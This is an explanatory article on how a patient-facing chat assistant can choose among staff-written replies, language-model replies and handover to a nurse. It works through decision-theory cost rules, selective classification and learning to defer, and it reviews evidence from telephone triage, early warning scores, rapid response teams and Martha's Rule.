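# When an AI assistant should use a curated answer, hand over to a person or write its own reply

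## Three ways to answer and the rule for choosing among them

Many hospitals, pharmacies and insurers let patients put questions to a chat assistant. The assistant can usually send a text that staff wrote in advance, have a large language model (a program that learned to write from a vast body of text) compose a reply, or hand the question to a person. Each of these sometimes goes wrong, and the harm from a mistake depends on which one made it. Choosing among them is a fairly old problem in decision theory. In the 1950s the engineer C. K. Chow asked when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character instead of guessing at it.

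Suppose a patient writes to a clinic at nine in the evening, "I forgot my blood-pressure tablet this morning. Do I take it now, or two tomorrow? I've also felt dizzy since lunch." The clinic has a reply about missed tablets that its pharmacist approved last year. It tells patients to take the tablet when they remember, unless the next one is nearly due, and never to take two together.

The pharmacist's text, sent unchanged, is a *curated answer*, a reply that people wrote or approved before the question arrived. It deals well with the tablet but doesn't cover the dizziness. A *generated answer*, which the language model writes for this question, can deal with both, but nobody has checked it. Many services first give the model passages from a document collection (*retrieval-augmented generation*), which may make the answer right more often, but the text is still new and unchecked. *Deferral*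 passes the question to a person, here a nurse, who can ask how bad the dizziness is and open the patient's record. But the nurse may have forty other messages waiting or be off duty until eight. *Escalation* moves the patient to more urgent or more expert help, as when the nurse decides that a doctor should see the patient tonight or the assistant tells the patient to ring an emergency line.

The *routing signal* is the score or rule that determines the route, and the *threshold* is the value of that signal at which the route changes. The *fallback* is what happens when the assistant does not generate a reply freely.

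### Declining and refusing

An assistant can also send no answer. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on language models, defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query, including a plain "I don't know", a hedged half-answer and the refusal of a harmful request. That definition is too broad for routing. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) separates three causes and illustrates each with a pair of nearly identical questions. A model should abstain when asked when the film *Casino Royale* came out, because more than one film has that title, but it can answer if the question specifies the 2006 film. It should abstain when asked who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, because the novel does not exist, but it can answer the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. And it should refuse to write a tutorial on picking the lock of a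 front door, however much it has learned about locks.

*Abstention* is best kept for the case Chow's theory covers, in which the system declines because it lacks the knowledge or evidence, and would answer if its probability of being right were high enough. A policy refusal doesn't depend on confidence. If a clinic forbids its assistant to recommend opioid doses, the assistant should refuse whether it is 50% or 99% sure of the correct dose. A confidence threshold can't express such a ban, so the ban needs a separate rule that runs before any scoring. An unclear question usually calls for a question back to the patient. If a service logs all three under one heading, a manager who sees a 30% "abstention rate" may lower the threshold to reduce it. That will produce more wrong answers, and the rate will barely move if most of the 30% were policy refusals.

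### Chow's rule

Chow's 1970 paper gave the rule its standard form. In the general statement by Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a system should abstain when the expected cost of its best answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. The algebra is short. Let p be the probability that the answer is right. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs W, and abstaining costs A. Answering then costs (1 − p) × W on average, and it is worth doing as long as

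(1 − p) × W ≤ A, which rearranges to p ≥ 1 − A/W.

If the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 20 for a wrong answer, the threshold for answering is 1 − 1/20, or 95%. An answer with a 97% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.6, so the assistant sends it. At 93% the expected penalty is 1.4, so the assistant abstains. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two penalties. It is 75% if a wrong answer is four times as bad as abstaining, and 99% if it is a hundred times as bad. If the two are equally bad, there is never a reason to abstain.

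People who run health services tend to dislike putting a number on W, but they do so by setting a threshold. If an assistant answers whenever it is at least 80% sure, one wrong answer counts as much as five needless handovers, whether or not anyone in the clinic would agree with that ratio.

Researchers who test language models often turn the penalties into points. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ points for a correct answer, takes away τ for a wrong one and gives zero for abstaining, where τ is the threshold. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score for answering is p − τ, so answering scores better on average than abstaining exactly when p is above 0.85. This is equivalent to Chow's rule, except that it maximizes points instead of minimizing penalties.

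A model may not apply the rule even when its instructions state it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models, using short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered the abstention rate, by less than a percentage point, when it should have increased it. Larger models do somewhat better. Moon cites earlier work by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than a model that always abstained. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds the fault in how models act on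 their confidence. Their stated confidence stayed the same as the penalty for errors grew, which is correct because a penalty doesn't change what a model knows. But they kept answering when their stated confidence called for abstaining.

The obvious remedy is to have ordinary software outside the model read a score and apply the threshold. By design, raising Moon's external threshold could never increase the share of questions answered. This controls how often the assistant answers but doesn't ensure that the score is reliable, and whether language models can score themselves well has to be tested. When Moon tuned the score on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another, the external threshold did worse at 75% than the crude "I abstain" line.

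### Comparing three costs

Chow's rule treats abstaining as the end of the story, at a fixed price. In a clinic the patient still needs an answer, and what the patient gets next may be good, bad or late. So the single cost A has to give way to an expected cost for every route that is open:

- curated answer: (1 − f) × M, where f is the probability that the stored text fits the question and M is the cost of sending one that doesn't fit;
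- generated answer: (1 − p) × W, as before;
- person: T + D + (1 − h) × W, where T is the cost of staff time, D the cost of the delay, and h the probability that the person gets it right.

The assistant chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. The formula for the cost of handing over to a person follows a standard form in this research. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of consulting an expert as a weighted penalty for the expert's errors plus a fixed amount.

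This example illustrates the rule with invented numbers. Losses are measured in units of the nurse's time for one message, so T = 1. A daytime reply takes about an hour, and the wait adds a loss of 0.5 for the patient. The nurse is right 98% of the time. A wrong answer is a loss of 20, whoever gives it. A stored text that doesn't fit is a loss of 10, on the guess that it more often leaves a patient uninformed than misled. (A clinic might find the opposite, since a pharmacist's approval could make patients trust a text that wasn't meant for their case.) The expected loss from handing any question to the nurse is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.9.

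| Question | Curated answer | Generated answer | Nurse, daytime | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed tablet only | 5% × 10 = 0.5 | 7% × 20 = 1.4 | 1.9 | Curated answer |
| Missed tablet and dizziness | 60% × 10 = 6.0 | 12% × 20 = 2.4 | 1.9 | Nurse |
| Tablet before or after breakfast? | 90% × 10 = 9.0 | 3% × 20 = 0.6 | 1.9 | Generated answer |

Each percentage is the chance that a route fails. For the patient with dizziness, the stored text has a 40% chance of being enough, because there is a 40% chance that the dizziness isn't a sign of anything serious.

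If that patient's message arrives at nine in the evening instead of in the afternoon, no nurse will read it until morning. Suppose this delay counts as 3 instead of 0.5. The nurse's total rises to 4.4 while the generated answer's stays at 2.4, so the generated answer is now the better choice. It still has a 12% chance of being wrong, so Chow's rule with its threshold of 95% would have rejected it.

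In general, a generated answer is worth sending when p ≥ 1 − B/W, where p is the probability that it is right, W is the loss if it is wrong, and B is the expected loss from the best alternative. For the missed tablet on its own, where a good stored text brings B down to 0.5, the generated answer would have to be at least 97.5% likely to be right. The threshold is 90.5% for the breakfast question and 78% for the dizzy patient at night. A service that uses one threshold for everything is at best averaging over these.

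The night-time result is questionable because W may be too low. A wrong answer about dizziness can do far more harm than a wrong answer about breakfast. If W is 60, the generated answer has a loss of 7.2, the stored text 6.0, and waiting for the nurse 5.2. Waiting is now the best option, but all three losses are high, which suggests that the list of options is too short. A fixed reply that tells patients with dizziness to ring an out-of-hours line is also a curated answer, written by staff for the symptom rather than the tablet. If the total loss from the call is two or three units, this reply is better than the other three options.

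### Coverage and selective risk

A manager can judge the same choice by two overall rates. *Coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers itself, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Both terms come from research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines both formally and calls the relation between them the risk–coverage trade-off. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores are reliable, also lowers selective risk. The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold.

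Suppose an assistant scores its generated answers to 1,000 questions, and staff later mark every answer. Had the assistant answered everything, 154 answers would have been wrong. Three thresholds give three points on its curve:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong among these | Selective risk | Passed on | Right answers withheld | Total cost (1 and 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 600 | 454 | 760 |
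| 85% | 650 | 33 | 5.1% | 350 | 229 | 1,010 |
| 70% | 850 | 79 | 9.3% | 150 | 75 | 1,730 |

The total penalty uses Chow's original values, 1 for each question passed on and 20 for each wrong answer. The 95% threshold has the lowest total, as the rule predicts, even though it withholds 454 correct answers. Staff will notice that the assistant would have correctly answered three quarters of the questions passed to them. If the penalty for a wrong answer is only 5, the totals become 640, 515 and 545, and the middle threshold has the lowest.

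Chow's rule applies a threshold to each question, which is different from setting a target for average accuracy. A clinic that asks for "95% accuracy on whatever the assistant answers" would nearly get it with the 85% threshold in the middle row, where selective risk is 5.1%. But that figure is an average, and the easy questions keep it low. The 250 questions with scores between 85% and 95% contain 25 errors, which cost 500, whereas handing over all 250 would have cost 250.

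Targets are still useful because, as Franc and colleagues point out, the harm from an error and the harm from abstaining may be measured in different units, so nobody can state their ratio. A service can set a maximum selective risk and answer as many questions as that allows. It can also set a minimum coverage, for instance because its nurses can handle only 350 messages a day, and make the selective risk as low as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that these two approaches and Chow's lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to rank the questions by expected error and answer those below a cutoff, though the approaches differ in where they put the cutoff.

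The best possible curve comes from a perfect ordering, which places every right answer above every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure real systems against this ordering. The assistant in the example is right on 846 questions out of 1,000. With a perfect ordering, it could answer those 846 without error, and if it answered 850 it would make 4 mistakes instead of the 79 it actually makes. They trace this gap to several sources. Some questions have no predictable answer, so even an ideal system must sometimes be wrong. The model may also be too weak, its scores may put questions in the wrong order, the test sample may be small, or the questions may have changed since the tests.

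El-Yaniv and Wiener worked out when a learner can avoid all errors by declining to answer some cases. They assume the cases are noise-free, meaning that some rule in a known set classifies every one correctly. The learner sees examples, keeps all the rules that agree with them, and answers only where the remaining rules are unanimous. It then never errs, and if the set of rules is finite, the share of cases it must reject shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples. If the set is infinite, the learner may have to reject every case, which happens even with simple linear rules for some distributions of cases. Patients' questions are far from noise-free, so anyone promised an assistant that makes no errors should ask how many questions it answers.

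### Calibration and ranking

A score can be good in two largely unrelated ways. *Calibration* means that the stated probabilities match how often answers are right, so 90% of the answers scored 90% are right. Good *ranking* means that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

Halving every score in the 1,000-question example would ruin calibration, since an answer that scored 96% would now score 48%. But if the threshold were halved too, the assistant would answer the same 400 questions and make the same 8 errors. Rabanser and Papernot state the general result that rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't change which questions are accepted at any given coverage, so the risk–coverage curve stays the same.

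*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found the same pattern in models that decide whether online content is harmful. All six general-purpose models in the study were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by one constant, cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It didn't change any decisions or the order of confidence, so human reviewers with a fixed amount of time would have received the same items as before. Calibration can also be a misleading guide to the risk–coverage curve. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models in the main ranking, 0.127 against 0.195 for Qwen2.5-7B, but its average error along the curve was 0.246, against 0.096 for Qwen. Qwen would therefore have been the better choice for use with human review, despite its worse calibration. Part of the difference along the curve is due to accuracy, since OLMo was right on 68%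 of items and Qwen on about 80%.

With more than two possible answers, temperature scaling can change the order slightly, and Rabanser and Papernot note that others have measured small gains from this. In their own tests on images, it left the gap to the perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because disagreement among the networks adds information about which answers are doubtful, while temperature scaling only rescales the existing scores.

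Calibration hardly matters for a single route with a threshold that staff set by trial on marked examples. It matters when the threshold is calculated from costs, because answers with 95% confidence then have to be right 95% of the time. It matters a great deal when there are several routes, because the router may compare scores that measure different things. Assistants commonly choose a stored text by a similarity score, which measures how close the new question is to the one the text was written for. Suppose the best stored text has a similarity of 0.92 and the generated answer has a confidence of 0.90. A router that takes the higher number sends the stored text. Suppose staff then check old cases and find that texts with a similarity of 0.92 fit only 70% of the time, while generated answers at 0.90 are right 90% of the time. With the costs used earlier, the stored text has an expected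 cost of 3.0 and the generated answer 2.0, so the router should have sent the generated answer.

The solution is to convert each route's score into a probability using labelled examples from that route or, for stored answers, to use a matching method with an error guarantee. The conversion keeps the order of scores within each route but changes the order between routes, which is what the router uses to choose. So although rescaling is harmless for a single curve, that result doesn't carry over to a service that mixes curated and generated answers.

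Conversions can go wrong too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of input. A clinic might set one threshold for appointments, another for medicines and a third for symptoms. Drift, where new data differs from the training data, is a harder problem. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly shifted data, including cancer-detection images from a different hospital system, and the curves fell further below the perfect ordering as the shift grew. The classifiers gave wrong answers with high confidence, and a threshold can't catch those. A new drug or a flu season could cause the same kind of errors in an assistant that staff tuned in June.

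### When the person is not the better judge

Unlike Chow's rule, the three-cost comparison includes h, the probability that the person gets the answer right. If h were the same for every question, the person's cost would be constant and Chow's rule would apply unchanged. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved this equivalence in *Predict Responsibly* and called the more realistic problem, in which the person is better at some cases than at others, *learning to defer*.

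Their example is melanoma. A model is poor at recognising the rare form without pigment, so a confidence threshold sends those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, every such handover makes the outcome worse, even though the model's low confidence was justified. In the clinic example, suppose a patient asks whether a new antifungal interacts badly with the blood-pressure tablet. The generated answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the nurse, who rarely deals with antifungals, has a 78% chance. The expected loss is 0.20 × 20 = 4.0 for the generated answer and 1.5 + 0.22 × 20 = 5.9 for the nurse. For the missed tablet with dizziness, the nurse had the lower expected loss, although the model had an 88% chance of being right. So the best policy gives the nurse the question where the model's confidence is higher and has the model answer the other, which no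 threshold on that confidence could do.

An 80% chance of being right about a drug interaction is low. Asking a pharmacist who is right 97% of the time, with a penalty of 3 for time and delay, would have a total expected penalty of 3.6, which is better than either alternative. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats the general case of several experts, each with a different penalty. Abstention in Chow's sense is the special case of one expert with a constant penalty.

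In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show that the best possible rule for the version without fees is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right on the case. Earlier researchers estimated the two probabilities separately and compared them, but Mozannar and Sontag object that the model then never adapts to the person. They describe a population with two groups, where the expert is perfect on the larger one and a simple model cannot fit both at once. A model trained alone tries to fit both groups and ends up good at neither, whereas one trained together with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and concentrate on the smaller.

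They tested this on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated human drawn from the labels that real people had given the same pictures. That human was right 95.2% of the time. Joint training produced a combined accuracy of 96.3%, while the method of separate estimates reached 95.1%, no better than the human working alone. However, the jointly trained system passed 48% of pictures to the human, and the other passed about 21%. Per hundred pictures, joint training avoided 1.2 errors but asked for 28 more human judgements. At those rates, the extra work is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 23 times as much as a judgement. With the ratio of 20 from the patient example, the less accurate system would have had a slightly lower total cost. The comparison isn't quite fair to Mozannar and Sontag, because they trained with no fee for the human and their method can include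 one. It does show why judging a system that can hand work to people requires a coverage figure as well as an accuracy figure.

Madras and colleagues studied deferral to a decision-maker who is less accurate overall than the model. They used records of criminal defendants and of patients, and simulated the decision-maker with a second network that saw one extra piece of information. To make it unreliable, they flipped 30% of its decisions about younger defendants and male patients. The model learned to pass it fewer cases from those groups and more from the others. On the defendants' records, the best combinations of model and decision-maker beat either one alone, so even a less accurate decision-maker helped once the model had learned which group it judged less reliably.

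Deferral can also make a system more biased than either the model or the person is alone. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the model and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the method of separate estimates divided the tweets between them, the gap was 0.449. Testing the model and the expert separately would have missed this, because the larger gap came from which tweets went to each.

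All of these humans were simulated and had stable habits. A real nurse gets tired and probably answers the fortieth message less well than the fourth, so h depends on how many questions the assistant sends. Learning h also requires records of what staff answered and whether they were right, but clinics usually keep only the answers. Without records of correctness, a service falls back on assuming that the person is always right, which makes deferring every question on which the model has low confidence look like the safest policy.

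A nurse who sees only the patient's message will make different mistakes from one who also sees the medication record, but fetching the record takes time. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to the choice of what information to give each expert. For each expert, its rule finds the source of information that gives the lowest loss, with no extra information as one of the options, and then picks the expert whose lowest loss is smallest. An obvious way to train such a system is to multiply a penalty for the choice of expert by a penalty for the choice of information, but this can pick the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert's loss is 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and the second's is 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert with no extra information. The training method rates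 the two experts at 0.60 and 0.40 and picks the second, because it counts the first expert's 0.90 option, which the system would never have used.

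## How telephone triage and hospital wards decide when to escalate

Health services had to choose between standard advice, a nurse and an ambulance long before language models existed. Telephone lines use a script of questions to decide when to escalate, and hospital wards use a score that nurses add up from vital signs. Tests of both methods are relevant to chat assistants because many of the failures came after the rule had correctly identified a patient who needed help.

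### Scripted questions on the telephone

People in England with an urgent problem that isn't plainly life-threatening can ring NHS 111, the National Health Service's advice line. The call handler usually has no clinical qualification and reads questions from software called NHS Pathways. The first questions check for signs of an immediate threat to life, such as unconsciousness, heavy bleeding or a struggle to breathe, and a yes to any of them normally brings an ambulance. The handler then asks about the main symptom, ruling out its dangerous causes before the milder ones, but doesn't try to reach a diagnosis. The call ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes. Most combine a service with a deadline, such as going to an emergency department within an hour or speaking to a GP (a family doctor) within six hours. In others, the caller stays at home and follows advice that the handler reads out.

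That advice is a curated answer, but the caller's replies determine which text the handler reads, not its similarity to the caller's opening words. If the patient who asked about a missed blood-pressure tablet and mentioned dizziness at the end had telephoned, the handler would have asked about symptoms such as collapse, chest pain and weakness on one side before discussing the tablet. An assistant that looks for the stored text closest to the message would start with the tablet, because most of the message is about it.

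The handler can also pass the call to a nurse or paramedic, for instance when the caller has several illnesses or the replies don't fit the options on the screen. In many American and Canadian call centres, nurses answer from the start, using the Schmitt-Thompson protocols. The physician Barton Schmitt wrote the protocols for children, and the physician David Thompson wrote those for adults. Each protocol covers one symptom and lists its questions in descending order of urgency. The nurse stops at the first yes, and that question's place on the list determines whether the patient should ring an ambulance, come in that day or wait. A nurse who thinks the recommended response isn't urgent enough can choose a more urgent one.

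*Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*, a 2011 review by Huibers and colleagues, found that triage was safe for 97% of all patients in ten observational studies and for 89% of those with high urgency. In ten other studies, which used simulated patients with dangerous problems, it was safe only 46% of the time. The 97% makes triage look safer than it is, because most callers aren't seriously ill and a service that never referred anyone urgently would also score well. The simulated calls have the opposite bias, because researchers picked cases that are easy to get wrong. *How Safe Is Triage by an After-Hours Telephone Call Center?* (Kempe and colleagues, 2006) found that for about every 600 calls, one child whom nurses had not referred urgently was soon admitted to hospital.

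Unnecessary referrals are far more common. Anderson and Roland (2015) studied a scheme in which GPs reviewed nearly 1,500 calls where NHS 111 handlers were about to send the caller to an emergency department. The GPs recommended the emergency department for only about a quarter of them, though they may have been wrong about some of the rest. Turner and colleagues (2013) compared the first four NHS 111 areas with areas that didn't yet have the service, and found no fall in emergency department visits and a rise of about 3% in ambulance incidents.

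### Why the two errors have different limits

*Under-triage* means treating an urgent case as less urgent than it is, and *over-triage* is the reverse. A service that sends three people to hospital needlessly for each one who should go may still be doing the right thing. The reasoning is the same as in Chow's rule. If q is the probability that a caller needs urgent care, U the cost of missing an urgent case and O the cost of a needless referral, the handler should escalate when

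q > O / (O + U).

If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a needless referral, the handler should escalate whenever the probability that the caller needs it is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Among callers at that cutoff, 20 out of 21 would not need escalation.

Trauma systems have turned this reasoning into explicit targets. An ambulance crew has to decide whether to take an injured person to a specialist trauma centre or to the nearest hospital. The American College of Surgeons' Committee on Trauma accepts about 5% under-triage and 25% to 35% over-triage. The limits are unequal because a severely injured patient in the wrong hospital may die, while a lightly injured one in a trauma centre mostly takes up staff time and a bed. They also have to be unequal because crews judging injuries at the roadside can't reduce under-triage to 5% without sending trauma centres many people who turn out to be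 fine.

People calculate over-triage in two ways, so the same percentage can mean different things. Suppose 100 of 1,000 injured people are severely injured, and a crew sends 95 of those 100 to the trauma centre. If over-triage is the share of lightly injured people who go there, a 35% limit allows 315 needless trips. If it is the share of the trauma centre's arrivals who didn't need to be there, the same limit allows only 51. A clinic that borrows the figure for its chat assistant has to decide which definition to use. Real crews also miss the first target by a wide margin. Newgard and colleagues (2016) found that the American field-triage guidelines identified only about two thirds of seriously injured patients.

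### Adding up vital signs

A nurse on a hospital ward can measure a patient's temperature and blood pressure, which a nurse on the phone cannot do. Hospitals in England use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017. The nurse gives each measurement 0 to 3 points according to how far it is from normal, and adds 2 if the patient is receiving extra oxygen. A breathing rate of 12 to 20 breaths a minute scores 0, 21 to 24 scores 2, and 25 or more scores 3.

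Here are two sets of readings for an invented patient, a woman of 68 two days after bowel surgery.

| Measurement | 2 p.m. | Points | 3 p.m. | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 | 96% | 0 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | 0 | Oxygen | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 104 | 1 | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
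| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6** | | **7** |

No single reading at 2 p.m. is alarming, so a list of red flags would probably have missed her, but her total score of 6 is above the first threshold of 5. At 5 or more, the nurse must inform the medical team immediately, a clinician with skills in acute illness must assess the patient urgently, and staff must repeat the readings at least every hour. By 3 p.m. oxygen has improved her saturation, so she may look better on the monitor, but her score has risen because she now needs oxygen to reach that level. At 7 or more, the nurse calls a more senior doctor, a team with critical-care skills assesses the patient as an emergency, and staff monitor her continuously. A single measurement that scores 3 also prompts a call to the medical team, whatever the total.

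Two thresholds make sense because many calls at a score of 5 are false alarms, and the staff who answer them cost less to summon than an intensive-care team. This is deferral with several experts, as described in the previous section, but it uses fixed cutoffs instead of calculating a cost for each patient.

### A trial in which staff often didn't call

Before NEWS2, Australian hospitals tested whether such calls save lives. MERIT, a randomised trial, assigned whole hospitals either to introduce a medical emergency team, which ward staff could call before a patient's heart stopped, or to continue as before. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* describes two months of data collection, four months of staff training and six months of running the system. Researchers counted cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths on the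 wards, but excluded arrests and deaths of patients with an order not to resuscitate. Staff could call the team if a patient met a simple criterion, such as a systolic blood pressure below 90, or if they were seriously worried about the patient for any reason.

The trial covered 23 hospitals, 12 of which had the new team. In 2005, Hillman and colleagues reported 5.31 events per 1,000 admissions in those hospitals and 5.86 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff at the hospitals with the team made more emergency calls, 8.7 per 1,000 admissions compared with 3.1 at the others. But they had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later had an unplanned admission to intensive care.

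That figure alone could explain much of the result. If a team prevented a third of the bad outcomes whenever somebody called it, and somebody called it 30% of the time, events would fall by about 10%, close to the measured difference of 9%. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery*, a study of a single hospital, adds that MERIT had too few hospitals for how much they varied, which would make a 10% effect very hard to detect. Staff in the surgical study had 12 months of preparation, compared with four in MERIT, and made 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients, more than five times MERIT's rate. Long-term mortality fell. But surgical patients in one hospital aren't comparable to all the patients in MERIT's 23, so the study can't prove that more calls would have changed MERIT's result. MERIT is still fairly good evidence that people don't follow a rule just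 because it has been announced, but it is weak evidence against emergency teams.

Later studies mostly favour the teams, though few were randomised. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* reports that a systematic review by the Cochrane Collaboration screened nearly 5,000 studies and found only two randomised trials that qualified. One was MERIT. In the other, a round-the-clock, nurse-led service that also taught and helped ward staff reduced hospital mortality. The reviewers still judged the evidence inconclusive.

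Most of the other studies compare a hospital before and after it introduced a team. *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care* cites one in which unexpected deaths fell from 3.77 to 2.05 per 1,000 admissions and another in which cardiac arrests fell by 65%, along with several that found no benefit or even harm. Hospitals may improve over time for other reasons, and in MERIT, arrests and unexpected deaths fell across the two groups combined. A French study in *French Intensive Care Society, International congress* (2016) partly addresses this problem. One of four hospitals in Montpellier introduced a team, and its unexpected deaths fell from 21.9 to 17.4 per 1,000 admissions, while the other three saw no significant change. *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality* (Tobin and Santamaria, 2012) found lower mortality across Melbourne's hospitals once teams had been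 in place for two years, which fits the idea that staff take a long time to get used to calling them.

### Too many alarms

Having a computer call for help can reduce missed calls, but it also produces false alarms. Suppose nurses record 1,000 sets of readings, and 10 of them come from patients who will become critically ill within a day. The score reaches the threshold for 8 of those 10 and for 90 of the other 990. Staff then receive 98 alarms, of which 8 are real. A nurse who has to answer about a dozen alarms to find one sick patient may reasonably start to take alarms less seriously, which is called *alert fatigue*.

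In *Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert for Patient Deterioration*, Bedoya and colleagues (2019) studied two American hospitals that had built the original NEWS into their electronic records, with an automatic alert to the nurse. The system had minimal impact, and frontline nurses largely ignored the alerts. The problem in MERIT was that staff failed to make calls, but here they failed to respond to automatic ones. Lowering an assistant's threshold for handing over to a nurse can therefore mean that the nurse receives more urgent messages but reads fewer of them properly.

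### Letting patients and families call

Martha Mills was 13 when she died in 2021. She had injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle, and in hospital she developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Her family told staff that she was getting worse, but staff did not act. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

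NHS England's *Martha's Rule* describes the scheme that followed. Staff ask patients at least daily how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Any member of staff who thinks colleagues are not responding to a deteriorating patient can ask a different team for a rapid review. Patients, families and carers can do the same by ringing a dedicated number at their hospital. All hospital trusts in England must introduce the scheme on their acute wards by the end of March 2027. The government extended it to maternity services in June 2026, and it will reach every emergency department by March 2028.

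Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that people had made more than 19,000 calls by July 2026, including a record 1,678 that month. Of the 16,160 calls up to May, 72% came from families and carers, and 4,986 (31%) concerned an acutely deteriorating patient. The review changed the patient's treatment in 2,965 cases, and 664 of those patients moved to intensive care, a specialist or some other higher level of care.

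About 18% of all calls led to different treatment for a deteriorating patient. These calls alone justify the scheme as long as one such change in treatment is worth more than five or six reviews. Another 4,208 calls dealt with clinical problems such as late medication or tests, and 4,107 dealt with poor communication or discharge plans.

Between June 2025 and May 2026, the early warning score would not have triggered a review in 82% of the calls about deterioration. Of those calls, 14% led to a transfer and 55% to another change in treatment. The calls come disproportionately from patients whom the score missed, because families have no reason to ring when a high score brings a doctor promptly. The score therefore can't be assumed to miss 82% of all deteriorating patients. Nobody knows how many of the patients it missed would have been treated by the ward an hour later anyway. But the figures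 show that relatives notice things that vital signs don't show, or don't show yet.

The remaining calls are closer to what happened in MERIT. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 439 in which the score recorded before the call was already high enough to trigger a review, but the caller still felt that nobody was responding. Of these reviews, 360 led to a transfer or a change in treatment, so the threshold had correctly flagged the patients but the response to it had apparently failed.

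Hospitals received only 1,180 calls in March 2026, or five or six for each site that reported, in a month with about 1.5 million admissions nationally. That is less than one per 1,000 admissions, though some hospitals had introduced the scheme on only a few wards. In a seven-month pilot in the emergency departments of seven trusts, people made 69 calls, and the departments needed no extra clinical staff. Calls by staff were more often about deterioration (60%, compared with 29% of calls by families and 20% of calls by patients). But staff made only 1,937 of the 13,481 calls up to March, so a staff-only line would have missed most of the deteriorating patients.

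Low numbers may also mean that people don't know about the line. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports that 32% of 2,047 people surveyed in September 2025 had heard of Martha's Rule, and that those with a higher education were four times as likely to know of it. It also lists people who face barriers to using the rule, including isolated patients, older people and those with cognitive impairments or limited English. These patients may also be the least able to press their case with ward staff.

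### Testing an assistant on telephone-triage cases

In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, Patwardhan and colleagues (2026) tested a chat assistant against limits like those trauma systems use. The assistant, from the health company Verily, questions adults about their symptoms and recommends immediate care, a non-urgent appointment or self-care. It ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model.

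The researchers wrote 800 synthetic cases based on Briggs' telephone-triage protocols for nurses, a published set similar to Schmitt-Thompson, and kept 772 after removing duplicates and two cases with patients under 18. A second program played the patient and gave details only when the assistant asked. Five physicians reviewed each case without seeing the assistant's advice. The researchers treated the most common judgement of urgency as correct, and used the higher level if two tied.

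Before the analysis, the team set separate limits for each kind of error. They based the 5% limit for urgent cases partly on the trauma guidance, because no accepted standard exists for remote advice to adults.

| Error | Cases | Rate | 95% interval | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case sent to a lower level of care | 28 of 406 | 6.9% | 4.6–9.8% | 5% |
| Non-urgent case told to use self-care | 56 of 305 | 18.4% | 14.2–23.2% | 15% |
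| Case sent to a higher level than needed | 40 of 364 | 11.0% | 8.0–14.7% | 30% |

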